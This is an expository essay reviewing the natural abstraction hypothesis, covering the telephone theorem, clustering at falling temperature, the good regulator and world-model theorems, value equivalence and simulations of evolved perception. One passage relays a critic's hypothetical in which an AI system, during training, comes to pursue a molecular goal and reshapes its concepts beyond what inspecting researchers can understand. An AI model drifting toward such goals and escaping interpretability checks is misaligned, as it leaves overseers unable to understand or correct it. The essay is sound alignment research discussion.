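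The theorem also requires someone to divide the system into variables, and one division can contain redundancy that another lacks, as in the row of magnets. In reply to Chan, Lang and Jenner, Wentworth argued that the local structure of physics strongly favours one division, so the only remaining choice is how to describe each patch of space, which does not affect the mutual information between patches.

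One of the three was only partly persuaded, because many small, overlapping changes of description can add up to a change that involves the whole system. Bob's record of the magnets supports this doubt, since each of its later entries compares only two neighbouring magnets.

### What has been proved

Chan, Lang and Jenner formally proved the telephone theorem for chains of variables that are either discrete or have a probability density. They showed that the probabilities P[M₀ | Mₙ] converge as n grows. This needed more care than the informal proof suggests, because changes that shrink towards zero at each step can still add up to a large change.

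*A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023) objects that the theorem covers only the infinite case, and that its conclusion there is not the limit of any sensible result about finite cases. This objection seems too harsh on the first part of the proof, which holds at every layer. For example, if the original contains one bit of information, fewer than ten layers can lose more than a tenth of a bit each, however long the chain is.

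The objection is stronger against the summary itself. After 20 noisy relays, the final message is yes 50.6% of the time if the original was yes and 49.4% if it was no. An exact summary still has to keep the original bit because the two probabilities differ. To discard it, you have to decide how small a difference to ignore. Wentworth has agreed that finite approximations are the right approach.

In 2023 the argument linking distance to redundancy was only a sketch. It uses Wentworth's test of erasing and redrawing one variable at a time. Each variable belongs to at most one layer, so when you redraw it, the other layers still determine the long-distance summary. The summary therefore doesn't change, which would make it a function of the redundant information. But the constraints between layers may be exact only in the limit, as with the average length of the strings, and small errors can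 build up over many redraws. Chan, Lang and Jenner also wanted a precise account of the limit where both the number of variables and the number of redraws go to infinity.

Wentworth told them about another version that needs no layers. You choose a target, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, and remove parts of the system one by one, each time removing the part whose loss takes away the most information about the target. If the system has 1,000 parts and the answer contains one bit, at least one removal must lose no more than a thousandth of a bit. Just before that removal, you could remove any one of the remaining parts and lose almost nothing, so whatever they still reveal about the target is redundant. This version works for finite systems and needs no notion of distance, but you have to choose a target, and the remaining parts may reveal nothing about it.

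Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorem doesn't need an infinite chain either. But it assumes a variable that meets their two conditions, mediation and redundancy, and doesn't show that information that travels far will meet both. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, that information must be redundant, and the theorem's guarantee applies if the information also mediates between the parts.

Widely copied information often won't mediate between parts that are close together. If everyone in a village has heard the same news, you can learn it at any house, but next-door neighbours also know about each other's quarrels. The news accounts for everything two households both know only if they live far enough apart.

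## Whether the available concepts form a short list, and at what level of detail

Even if distant goals all depend on the same small amount of information about a system, two minds could still divide that information into different concepts. Wentworth thinks capable minds mostly won't, because the concepts worth having form a discrete set. His critics think a concept can vary continuously with a mind's goals, senses and methods of learning.

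### Values as a choice from a list

In April 2021, in the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth accepted that a mind's values determine which concepts it uses, so an alien might have no concept of a tree. But he expects no natural abstraction to be extremely close to "tree" without being identical to it. If human concepts all come from a set with gaps like this, and the set doesn't depend on values, a researcher could define those concepts precisely without first building a detailed model of what people value.

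His main evidence is how quickly people learn words. A yes-or-no example can at best halve the number of remaining meanings, so five examples can single out one meaning from at most 32. People learn words from a few examples, although there are vastly more than 32 ways to sort the possible arrangements of matter. A learner must therefore start with a short list of candidate meanings.

That seems right, but the short list could come from the learner's brain as easily as from the world. The argument also doesn't rule out concepts that differ only slightly. If you and I disagree only about whether one kind of sleet counts as snow, we can talk about snow for years without noticing.

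Wentworth answers that people disagree in this way about definitions, not about the concepts themselves. Lawyers trying to define "airplane" keep revising the definition as new machines appear, and he takes this to mean that people are bad at putting their concepts into words. He also points out that when people first saw wood under a microscope, they concluded that trees are made of cells, not that they had been looking at "cell-trees" all along. This is a good example of a concept staying the same while beliefs about it changed, though one would expect that of things like trees.

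### The palette and the six clusters

One commenter doubted that there are gaps between the available concepts. Suppose you want to send someone a 256-by-256-pixel picture of a dog using only 100 colours, chosen to minimise the total squared error. The resulting palette changes slightly if you measure error by hue, saturation and lightness instead of red, green and blue, if you use a cruder method of choosing colours, or if the picture shows a slightly different dog or the same dog at a different angle. The commenter argued that concepts should likewise vary continuously with a mind's values, algorithms, training environment and senses.

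The best palette entry depends on how you measure error. If three pixels with brightness 10, 20 and 60 have to share one entry, their average, 30, gives the smallest squared error. If you measure the error on a logarithmic scale, which is closer to how eyes respond to light, the best entry is about 23.

Wentworth replied that the important words were "slightly different". He gave the example of points in six clusters, arranged in three columns and two rows. Different clustering algorithms will put the centres in slightly different places and give slightly different probabilities that a point belongs to a cluster. But they will nearly all find one of a few groupings: the six clusters, the three columns, the two rows or, if the algorithm is poor, one big cluster. Nobody would expect a continuous range of results between six clusters and one.

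Both sides agree that concepts can vary a little, but they disagree about whether that variation can ever lead a mind from one concept to another. *Natural Abstractions* allows, on Wentworth's behalf, that some ambiguity will remain around a concept, but not enough for one concept to blend into the next. Each side also chose an example that favours its view. The colours in a photograph of a dog mostly shade into one another, whereas Wentworth's points already have gaps between them.

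### Clusters that split as the temperature falls

A method from the early 1990s makes it possible to test how far the result depends on the measure. Rose (1991), in *Deterministic annealing, clustering, and optimization*, borrowed the idea of temperature from physics. You start with several cluster centres and give every point a share in each of them, in proportion to

e^(−d²/T),

where d is the distance from the point to the centre and T is the temperature. A point that is 1 unit from one centre and 3 units from another divides its membership 52% to 48% at T = 100, but gives the nearer centre more than 99.9% at T = 1. Each centre moves to the average position of the points, weighted by their shares.

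When T is high, every point belongs almost equally to every centre, so the centres sit together in the middle of the data. As T falls, they suddenly separate at a critical temperature, and each group may split again at a lower T. Rose derived the critical temperature exactly for the first split and approximately for the rest. According to *Cascade of Phase Transitions for Multi-Scale Clustering* (Bonnaire, Decelle and Aghanim, 2020), with T defined as above, the first split comes when T falls to twice the variance along the direction in which the data vary most, and the centres move apart along that direction. For later splits, one applies the same rule to each group of points separately.

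Suppose Wentworth's six clusters are very tight and equally large, with centres at x = −4, 0 and 4 and at y = −1 and 1. The variance of x is (16 + 0 + 16)/3, or about 10.7, and the variance of y is 1. The first split is therefore along x, at about T = 21, and the rows separate only at T = 2. Suppose instead that a mind's goals make differences in y matter five times as much, which is equivalent to stretching the y-axis by a factor of five. The rows are then at −5 and 5, the variance of y is 25, and the first split is along y, at T = 50.

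| Temperature | Original picture | Picture with y stretched fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50 | one cluster | one cluster |
| 50 to 21 | one cluster | two rows |
| 21 to about 8 | left and right, sharing the middle column | left and right within each row |
| About 8 to 2 | three columns | six clusters |
| Below 2 | six clusters | six clusters |

Both minds end with the same six clusters, as Wentworth would predict, and the goal changes only the order in which distinctions appear. Any stretch of less than about 3.3 leaves x first and any greater stretch puts y first, so a continuous range of goals produces only two results. Even a measure that favours a slanting direction allows few options, because a straight line through the middle of the picture that avoids the clusters can divide them into two groups in only three ways.

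A mind that can hold only two or three concepts learns the columns in the original picture and the rows in the stretched one. Knowing a point's column gives no information about its row, so the minds that learn from the two pictures are as far apart as the players on Harwood's pixel board. The same list of concepts may be available to both, but each has learned only part of it.

The stage with two clusters also fits poorly with the idea of a clean list. As T falls, the two centres move apart, from about 2.2 units either side of the middle at T = 15 to 2.6 at T = 10, and half of the middle column belongs to each. If the mind has to put every point wholly in one group, it can join the middle column to the left or the right column with the same error, so nothing in the data favours either choice.

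### Data without gaps

The result depends on the data having six clusters. Suppose instead that houses stand evenly along a straight road 12 kilometres long. The variance of their positions is 12, so the first split comes at T = 24 and divides the road at the 6-kilometre mark. Each half has a variance of 3, so by the same approximate rule the halves split at about T = 6, the quarters at about T = 1.5, and so on. Extending the road to 14 kilometres moves the first boundary to the 7-kilometre mark. No division of this road is more natural than a slightly different one, and a small change in the data or the measure moves every boundary.

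Another commenter on Wentworth's project asked how much of the relevant information a mind can keep with a limited number of bits, and whether the curve relating the two would look the same at every level of detail or have distinct stages. The table gives the smallest average squared error for each number of groups when every point belongs to just one group. The clusters have a standard deviation of 0.05 in each direction.

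| Groups allowed | Six tight clusters | Houses spread evenly along a road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 12 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.0050 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.0047 | 0.24 |

For the clusters, the sixth group removes nearly all the remaining error, and a seventh hardly helps. For the road, the sixth group removes about 31% of the remaining error and the seventh about 27%, and the curve has no natural stopping point. So, to answer the commenter's question, both kinds of curve exist, and which one a learner encounters depends on the domain.

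The commenter added that values may matter most when even the best summary is too large for a mind to hold, because the mind must then choose which useful information to discard. Wentworth answered that a mind can refer to a summary without holding all of it, just as people knew that something made the trees of a species alike before anyone could read their DNA. That explains how two people can mean the same thing by "oak", but not how either of them should choose which facts about oaks to remember.

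Researchers can sometimes tell genuine splits between clusters from accidental ones. Bonnaire and colleagues fitted 25 centres to artificial data with five clusters while lowering the temperature. For each centre, they measured the ratio of the spread of the points it represented to the spread that the temperature imposed. When centres separated to cover different clusters, the ratio rose to one and fell back. When they began to divide a single cluster along its random irregularities, the ratio rose through one and kept going. The method found all five clusters even when the researchers kept less than a third of the points. In another test, ten clusters in five dimensions looked like three at a coarser scale, and the method found the three first and the ten later. The method doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, but researchers still have to choose how to measure distance.

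The amount of data a learner has also limits how fine its concepts can usefully be. Still and Bialek (2003), in *How many clusters?*, argue that a finite data set determines a best temperature and a greatest number of resolvable clusters, since below some temperature the method starts describing accidents of sampling. A learner with more data can therefore justify finer distinctions than one with less, without either being mistaken. When there are no gaps between levels of detail, only this limit determines where a learner should stop.

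Whether a domain has gaps can depend on what one measures. In 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Mercury is only about twice as wide as Pluto, so a cut-off by size would look arbitrary. But the Earth has about 1.7 million times the mass of everything else near its orbit, apart from the Moon, while Pluto has less than a tenth of the mass of its neighbours. By that measure there is an enormous gap between the eight planets and the rest. The gap is a fact about the solar system, but its relevance depends on what an astronomer is studying. One who studies how solar systems form has reason to use this measure, while one who studies the geology of round bodies may care more about size and group Pluto with Mercury.

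### Blending the speed and temperature of a gear

Minds have to choose which quantities to track, as well as which objects to cluster together. A mind could track a gear's speed ω and its temperature T, or it could track blends of the two, aω + bT. These blends are a harder case for Wentworth than clusters are. Redundancy can't be the reason that minds would avoid them, because any patch of the gear that reveals both speed and temperature also reveals every blend.

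There may be another reason. Suppose that gears are equally likely to be still or turning (0 or 1) and, independently, cold or hot (0 or 1). Storing speed and temperature separately takes 2 bits. A mind could store their sum and difference instead without losing information, since these two numbers determine the originals. But the sum and difference take 1.5 bits each on average, or 3 bits in total, because they share one bit of information. For example, if the sum is 0 or 2, the difference must be 0.

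This lets a defender justify preferring the unmixed quantities without appealing to anybody's goals. The justification fails if speed and temperature each follow a bell curve with the same spread, because their sum and difference are then also independent of each other and the saving disappears. The defender then has to appeal to causes, such as a motor changing the speed and a flame changing the temperature.

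People do use some blended concepts, such as wind chill, which combines air temperature and wind speed in a single number for how cold it feels. In 2001 the American and Canadian weather services replaced the formula, and the figure for −10°C with a wind of 30 kilometres an hour went from about −27 to about −20. Wind chill has some physical basis, because it is meant to track how fast an exposed face loses heat, but a creature with fur would need different numbers. A defender of the short list can fairly say that everyone who uses wind chill also has the concepts of temperature and wind. Still, the new formula changed a useful concept, and both versions lie between "temperature" and "wind speed", where there should be no useful concepts if the list is short.

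### Too many natural abstractions

The hope that "human values" is a natural abstraction motivates much of Wentworth's work. If it is one, an AI system that models the world well will have nearly the same concept as people do, and its designers only need to direct it to that concept. One danger is that no such concept exists, and Charlie Steiner's *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them* points out another, that there are many.

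People have several ways of talking about one another, each with its own basic concepts, and more than one of them contains something called "human values". An economist may mean what people choose when they shop, a friend may mean what you would choose on reflection, and a priest may mean something else. Steiner argues that if any of these concepts is natural, nearly all of them probably are. He adds that abstractions needn't be discrete and that "it's perfectly possible to have a continuum". The structure of the world would then provide most, but not almost all, of the information needed to pick out a concept. The more similar concepts there are, the more carefully one would need to choose examples to point to the right one.

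A commenter on Wentworth's project gave a reason to expect this trouble with concepts about people in particular. The concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, but the concept of justice probably also depends on people's social instincts. Those instincts are complicated and came from a long, accident-filled evolutionary history, so the commenter doubted that they were one of a few natural alternatives. Wentworth replied that different people may use different concepts but that each concept they do use is unambiguous, which is what the commenter was questioning in the case of "justice".

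*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that abstractions can be more or less natural. A concept is more natural if more of the learning algorithms that can learn our universe efficiently tend to find it, and if most efficient descriptions of the universe contain it in a simple form. Efficient here means needing little data, time and memory. On this view, an AI system would tend to use the most natural concepts, so having many candidates needn't be a serious obstacle.

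Treating naturalness as a matter of degree seems sensible, but it gives up part of the original claim. The list no longer has a definite end, and somebody has to decide how to weight the learning algorithms. The same difficulty arose in counting the goals that a summary serves. The ranking also wouldn't help much if two concepts were almost equally natural.

The reply also suggests that the most natural concept would be a minimal summary of what the different versions have in common, not the values we would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. One commenter thought this conceded Steiner's point, since the system would learn something other than what we wanted, and another asked what anyone could use the summary for. The reply's author thought the summary would be safe for a system to optimise, but gave no argument.

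The gear example gives a reason to doubt that. Suppose one mind tracks the sum of speed and temperature and another tracks the difference. Both numbers contain the information about whether the gear's speed and temperature match, meaning that it is either hot and turning or cold and still. This shared information meets both of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions exactly. You can read it from either number, and once you know it, the two numbers are independent. Yet knowing it gives you no information about the gear's speed alone or its temperature alone. What several versions of a concept share can be perfectly natural and still leave out everything that anyone wanted the concept for.

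### Concepts that belong to a scale

Steiner's many concepts of human values all describe the same people at roughly the same level of detail. The physics-trained critic who doubted that instruments free us from the limits of our senses argued in 2026 that the difficulty is worse when the level of detail changes. She thinks physics is a patchwork of theories, each accurate over a certain range of sizes, speeds and masses, and each with its own objects and kinds of explanation. In her view, there is no single underlying description from which a learner could derive all the others.

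Her main evidence comes from the boundaries between theories. As the wavelength of light shrinks, the change from wave theory to ray theory is abrupt. For example, the surface of a swimming pool focuses sunlight into bright moving lines on the bottom. Ray theory predicts where the lines are but makes them infinitely bright. Wave theory predicts finite brightness and fringes, which get finer as the wavelength gets shorter but never fit the ray picture. To describe these lines, physicists use a mixture of both theories and some mathematics that belongs to neither. She concludes that a mind trained only on quantum simulations might form concepts with no counterpart in ours, and that giving it data from more scales might produce another patchwork instead of one unified set.

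She applies the same argument to gases, the defenders' favourite case. To calculate a gas's entropy, physicists divide its possible states into small cells and count the cells that fit what they have measured. They choose the size of the cells, so entropy isn't uniquely defined. This matters less than she suggests, because observers who choose different cells still agree about the change in entropy, which is what experiments measure. If you halve the width of the cells in each of the six dimensions that describe one particle, three for position and three for momentum, you get 64 times as many cells and every state's entropy rises by the same amount. When the gas expands to twice its volume at the same temperature, the number of cells open to each particle doubles whatever their size, so the increase in entropy is the same.

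A patchwork of concepts can also be a list. The six clusters form a patchwork of a sort, with columns at one temperature and separate clusters at another. These stages are distinct because the distances involved differ greatly, as they do in much of nature. An atom is about a hundred thousand times as wide as its nucleus, so a chemist can mostly ignore what happens inside the nucleus. Such gaps between scales are one of the better reasons to expect distinct concepts. People with different goals can also agree about which level of detail is useful, as the Chicago tree experts did about "oak" and "maple".

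The patchwork argument is a stronger objection to the claim that general minds will all share the same concepts. A mind whose goals and instruments belong to one scale has little use for the concepts of another. Defenders can reply that people have developed theories of both quarks and galaxies, so a capable mind isn't confined to the scale it started from. But people took thousands of years to develop those theories, and most people don't need either one.

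### Counting the concepts in between

Researchers could test much of this dispute by counting how often concepts differ between minds. They would need many minds with different goals and the same access to some domain, such as trees or tools. For every pair of minds, they could match each concept in one with the most similar concept in the other, then record how often a case fits only one of the two. If concepts come from a list with gaps between the entries, most matched concepts will differ on almost no cases or on a great many, with few in between. If goals can shift a concept by any amount, the rates of difference will spread out without a gap.

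Counting the available concepts requires a rule for how much disagreement to ignore. The least arbitrary rule is probably to test each mind twice and use the difference between its two results as the threshold. People, for example, sort things slightly differently from one week to the next, so two people whose concepts differ no more than that could count as having the same concept.

The World Color Survey recorded the colour terms of speakers of 110 unwritten languages. In 2003, Paul Kay and Terry Regier reported that the centres of the colour categories clustered across these languages far more than expected by chance. The boundaries vary, however, and many languages have one word for what English divides into green and blue. Wentworth could cite the clustering as support, and the palette commenter could cite the varying boundaries.

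Yet wavelengths of light form a continuous range, and at least part of the clustering probably comes from human vision, which doesn't space colours evenly. So a scarcity of intermediate concepts among people would show that people have a list, but not that the list comes from the world rather than from human senses. To show that, researchers would have to include minds with different senses as well as different goals. The number of intermediates would probably also vary by domain, with few for species of tree and many for hills, shades and moods. In that case the hypothesis would be true of some concepts and false of others, and Steiner's "human values" would be one of the most important to check.

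If intermediate concepts turned out to be common, two minds might still hold the same information and be able to translate, but they would need more examples. Five well-chosen yes-or-no examples are enough to identify one concept from a list of 32. For a blend such as aω + bT, specifying the proportions to within one part in a hundred takes about seven more. A concept that mixed ten such ingredients could need more than sixty, and each further halving of the error would add nine.

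## Whether an agent with many goals loses the bias of any one goal

The two programs on Harwood's pixel board learn different concepts because each has a single goal, given from the start. People have many goals and often don't know what they'll need until they need it. Wentworth thinks that such a mind has to keep whatever might be useful, so the peculiarities of any one goal have much less effect on its concepts.

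### Goals that arrive late

The critic who raised the example of the single gas molecule described the opposite possibility to Wentworth, who hopes to find familiar concepts inside an AI system and use them to direct it. During training, the critic said, the system might come to care about some arrangement of molecules and reshape its concepts to track it, and people who looked inside would no longer understand them. They could check repeatedly during training, but if concepts depend heavily on goals, they might need a trillion checks. The critic doubted that things were that bad. He also thought that a system whose concepts came from everyday tasks might pursue a molecular goal so clumsily that further training would remove it.

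Wentworth answered with the example of a game in which players find out how to win only near the end. They can still prepare before then, for example by gathering resources and information and building general-purpose tools. A mind with a goal like this benefits from learning many abstractions in advance and from being able to pick up new ones quickly. Humans can do both, he said, so a person could understand the molecular arrangement after paying attention to it. He expects a dangerous or highly useful AI system to be general in the same way. He thinks it would probably already track the general properties of humans, though not the details of particular people.

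The pixel board shows why this should work. Suppose a program learns only halfway through each round whether it will score for the halves or for the rim and middle. Both distinctions are useful to it, and together they divide the board into four regions of 10, 8, 10 and 8 squares. Two programs with different final goals would learn the same four regions if they faced the same uncertainty.

But the reply's two claims are in tension. If a general mind can pick up any concept when it needs one, it has less reason to hold that concept beforehand. Two such minds could understand each other with some effort and still use quite different concepts most of the time. Wentworth's argument that a mind has to learn in advance depends on how much the mind must decide before it knows its goal.

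### What a regulator has to remember

Wentworth had worked out a precise version of this idea in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. The title refers to a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, which claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that chooses actions to control an outcome, such as a thermostat.

The paper proved much less than its title claimed. It measured success by how predictable the outcome was, and one reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that a city government could make its streets very predictable by doing nothing and letting them fill with rubbish. The paper also counted a regulator as a model if the state of the system determined the regulator's action, so a regulator that takes the same action in every state counts as a model.

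In Wentworth's version, the regulator first sees some data X about a system S and decides what to store, which he calls M. Later it sees more data Y, and then it acts. The later data can change which action is best, so in effect they choose the game the regulator has to play. He assumes that:

- the regulator makes the best possible decisions on average;
- it has to store information from the first data until it acts;
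- it stores as little as it can while still making the best decisions;
- the possible games are varied enough that, whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for S, the best action differs in at least one game.

M must then correspond one-to-one with the probabilities P[S | X]. If two values of X give the same probabilities, the best action is the same in every game, and storing the difference would waste memory. If they give different probabilities, there is a game in which treating them as the same would lead to a worse decision.

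Suppose you look at the evening sky and estimate the chance of rain tomorrow. If you only have to decide whether to take an umbrella, and you take one whenever the chance is above 30%, you need to remember only yes or no. But suppose that in the morning a friend will offer to sell you a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, at a price you don't know yet. You should buy it if it costs less than $10 times the chance of rain. Since the price could be anything up to $10, you have to remember the chance itself, though you can forget what the clouds looked like. Anyone who saw the same sky and was equally uncertain about the price would need to remember the same number.

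This is good support for the claim that uncertainty about goals removes the bias of any one goal. The result also has the kind of form Wentworth wants, because the regulator discards the clouds and keeps only what bears on the system. But the theorem applies only after somebody has chosen the system S, and an agent with varied goals then keeps everything it knows about S, however much that is. M is one number if S is rain, but if S is tomorrow's weather at every point in the country and the games are varied enough, M has to contain the probability of every possible weather map.

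The assumption about games is also very strong. Another reader, who wanted to apply the theorem to neural networks, noted that their training examples might not be varied enough for every difference in probabilities to require different behaviour. He expected a network to store the information that had affected its performance so far. In that case, its past goals would still shape what it stores.

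Harwood later extended the original theorem in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, which allows the outcome to depend partly on chance. Conant and Ashby had assumed that the state and the action fully determine the outcome.

### Competence at long tasks

Wentworth's theorem requires a perfect regulator, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that an agent is fairly good at a wide range of goals. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal may be to reach a state, to complete a series of steps in order, or to do either of two such things. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed sequence of actions or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An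 agent has failure rate δ if, for each goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof extracts a model of the environment from the agent's choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time. You tell an agent to pull it 100 times and let it choose whether to aim for at most 60 openings or more than 60. A competent agent chooses the second. If you change 60 to 80, it chooses the first. You can infer from the number at which it switches that the probability is about 70%, even if the agent has never stated an estimate.

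The same method works for every action in every state. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain next state, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and the agent always performs as well as possible on goals of depth 201, the error bound is 0.05. An agent that succeeds only half as often as possible gives the same bound if its goals go to depth 401. For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability being estimated. If P is 0.001, the bound at depth 201 is about 0.003, so the estimate could be zero or about four times the true value. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited goals can have fairly sparse models that cover only the more common events.

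Richens and colleagues tested the method in a small experiment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and at every depth the agents failed completely at some goals. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error shrank in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model. The researchers prove this by constructing an agent that makes the best choice for every immediate goal whatever the true probabilities are, so nobody can work them out from its behaviour. This is a reason for caution about Wentworth's argument, because the agent has many goals and still learns nothing about the probabilities. The length of its goals, rather than their number, forces an agent to learn how its world works.

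The theorem supports the natural abstraction hypothesis on agreement between agents, but not on abstraction. Any two agents that are competent at the same long goals must have nearly the same probabilities in their behaviour, but these are probabilities of moving between states that the researchers defined in advance. On the pixel board, a state consists of the colours of all 36 squares and the position of the cursor, which gives about 2.5 trillion states. The theorem implies that a competent agent can predict changes between these states, but it could do so without the concept of a half, a rim or anything else larger than a square.

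The theorem also allows agents to understand the same environment differently. If two variables change at the same time, an agent may achieve every goal in that environment without knowing which of them causes the other. Richens and colleagues note that the agent would need to know this to cope with changes in the environment itself, so doing many tasks in one environment requires less knowledge than adapting to new environments. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), claims to remove that restriction.

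### One reward or many

The same tension between agreement and detail appears in work on how much of the world a planning agent has to model. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent if an agent gets the same results from either one in the calculations it needs for planning. Each calculation takes a policy and a function that assigns a value to every state, and gives the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, discounted for delay.

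Suppose a faulty lift takes you to floor 1, 2 or 3 with probability 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If you care only about reaching floor 1, a model with probabilities 0.2, 0.8 and 0 is wrong but just as useful to you as the true one. If you later care about floor 2 as well, you need the true probabilities. For a lift with 1,000 floors, you would need 999 suitably different ways of valuing the floors to rule out every wrong model.

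Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of adequate models shrinks as the number of policies and value functions grows, until only the true model is left. For 20 states and five actions, a complete description of how the world moves between states contains 1,900 free numbers. They show that if the agent considers five sufficiently different policies and ten sufficiently different value functions, at most 1,000 remain free, and that with 20 such functions none do.

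A new goal requires no new information if it only combines old ones. Someone who values floor 1 at $10 and floor 2 at $5 needs no more information than a pair of people who each care about one of those floors. So an agent could have thousands of goals and still have a very incomplete model of the world, if all its goals are mixtures of a few.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues later found a case in which the set of adequate models doesn't shrink to one (*Proper Value Equivalence*, 2021). They hold the reward fixed and require a model only to give the right long-run value for each policy. Even if the agent considers every possible policy, many models usually meet this requirement, and an agent that plans with any of them will find the best policy for the real environment. Suppose a robot delivers parcels along a corridor where somebody changes the pictures every day. The pictures never affect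 its deliveries, so its model can contain any rule for how they change, or none.

An agent that learns to do many things for one goal therefore keeps the bias of that goal. To lose it, the agent has to face different rewards, or not know yet which reward it will face. *Proper Value Equivalence* treats the freedom to ignore irrelevant things as an advantage, since the agent can use whichever adequate model is easiest to learn. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) argues that practical agents needn't model every detail of their environment and may do better if they don't try. Designers who want an efficient agent for one job have good reason to give it concepts that suit only that job.

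### Seeing what is useful and seeing what is there

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman has argued that evolution did something similar to our senses. His interface theory of perception holds that natural selection favours senses that represent how useful things are to an animal, and that these will almost never match how things really are. He compares perception to a computer desktop, where two files may appear in the same folder although the machine stores them in different places. Showing their true locations would only get in the user's way.

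For example, a frog may lay its eggs in brackish pools, where they die if the water is too salty or not salty enough. A frog that sees very salty and very fresh water as the same "bad" colour, and everything in between as "good", will do better than one that sees saltier water as one colour and fresher water as the other. When Hoffman and his colleagues simulated evolution with choices of this kind, strategies that matched usefulness drove strategies that followed the true order of the quantities to extinction.

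Some critics objected to Hoffman's definition of true perception, and others to his neglect of how perception adapts during an animal's life. One asked how an interface built for familiar situations could work in a new one. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, objected instead that the simulations gave each creature only one task. For example, the frog might also eat larvae that live in fresh water. If it sees fresh and very salty pools as the same colour, it will often search the wrong pools and go hungry.

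They repeated the simulations with more tasks. There were 11 resources in a fixed order, and each creature saw every resource as red or green. It knew which task it faced and chose the colour that was better on average for that task, but it couldn't change which resources looked red. A strategy counted as veridical, or true to the world, if all the red resources came before all the green ones or the other way round. About 1% of the possible strategies meet this condition.

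Each simulation began with 1,000 random creatures. In every generation they made 100 choices, and those that collected more had more offspring, with occasional random changes of colour. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of tasks and recorded which strategy was most common at the end. The most common strategy was veridical in 8% of simulations with one task, 12% with five, more than half with 200 and 97% with 2,000.

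Having just two tasks can remove the bias of either one if the tasks differ enough. The winning strategy was veridical in 10% of simulations when the payoffs for the two tasks were nearly identical, 91% when they overlapped by about half, and 100% when they overlapped by about a tenth.

This result is the best evidence here for Wentworth's view, because the creatures end up with a shared summary. Each creature has room for only one bit about each resource, and most evolve to use almost the same bit. With 2,000 tasks, 82% of the creatures put the boundary as near the middle of the 11 resources as possible, either between the fifth and sixth or between the sixth and seventh.

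Berke and colleagues state that the result holds only if creatures can't see things differently when their task changes, just as two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you have measured them. Psychologists disagree about how far this is true of people. The creatures must also have many more tasks than ways of perceiving, or they could devote a separate sense to each task. The researchers accept that the interface theory may be right about animals with few goals, such as dung beetles.

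The most important condition is that neighbouring resources have similar payoffs. Berke and colleagues would expect every strategy to be equally common if payoffs were random or jumped up and down from one resource to the next. In their simulations, payoffs were also equally likely to peak anywhere along the scale. If most tasks had required telling the four lowest resources apart, a boundary among those four would probably have won, and it would have been just as veridical as one in the middle. So the place of the boundary depends on the mix of tasks, although the order of the resources comes from the simulated world.

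### Goals drawn at random

Suppose that goals have nothing in common, and that each one labels each of the 36 squares on the pixel board black or white by a separate coin toss. An agent with one such goal can treat all the squares with the same label alike, but an agent with several can treat two squares alike only if every goal gives them the same label.

The board's 36 squares form 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs. One random goal gives both squares of a pair the same label half the time, so the probability that all k goals do so is 1/2ᵏ. On average, the agent can still merge 630/2ᵏ pairs.

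| Number of random goals | Average number of pairs never told apart | Average number of groups the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 315 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 79 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 20 | 21.8 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 35.4 |
| 20 | 0.0006 | 36.0 |

With ten goals, there is a slightly better than even chance that the agent has to treat every square separately. Each time the number of squares doubles, the agent needs only about two more random goals to tell the two squares in nearly every pair apart. On a board of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, which has about 500 billion pairs, 40 goals are enough.

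Two agents with different sets of ten random goals would therefore end up with nearly the same description of the board, without the bias of any one goal, but that description would just be the list of squares. Varied goals likewise lead Wentworth's regulator to the full probabilities and Grimm's planner to the true model. Having many goals is not enough to produce a small summary that different minds share.

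The goals could share some structure. If every goal gives all the squares in a row the same label, the agent never needs more than six groups, however many goals it has. This supports a new version of the critics' objection, because the goals' shared structure determines which groups are useful. The defenders' view requires something in the world to impose that structure.

### What noise and cost can add

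Noise can make the same summary enough for many goals. Suppose the squares are loose tiles. The agent arranges the colours, and then the wind shuffles the tiles at random within each 3-by-3 quarter of the board before anyone counts the score. Only the number of black tiles the agent put in each quarter now matters, so the 69 billion possible arrangements reduce to 10,000 combinations of four numbers. These four numbers are enough for every goal about the final board, including goals the agent hasn't learned yet.

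On this board, having more goals does lead to a small shared summary. An agent that wants a high average score on one random goal needs only a single weighted sum of the four numbers. An agent with four sufficiently different goals needs each of the four numbers, and a thousand more goals would require no further information. This is the argument about distant goals with time in place of distance, and it gives Wentworth's appeal to late-arriving goals the support it lacks on the original board.

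Memory limits complicate this. Wentworth's regulator is penalized for using memory, but it discards only information that no game requires. His theorem doesn't determine what to discard when there isn't room for everything useful. Suppose you can remember only one bit about tomorrow's chance of rain, and that every chance and every ticket price is equally likely. The best bit is then whether the chance is above 50%. If your friend always charges about 50 cents, the best bit is whether it is above 5%. The best summary again depends on which goals are likely, as it does in Berke's simulations.

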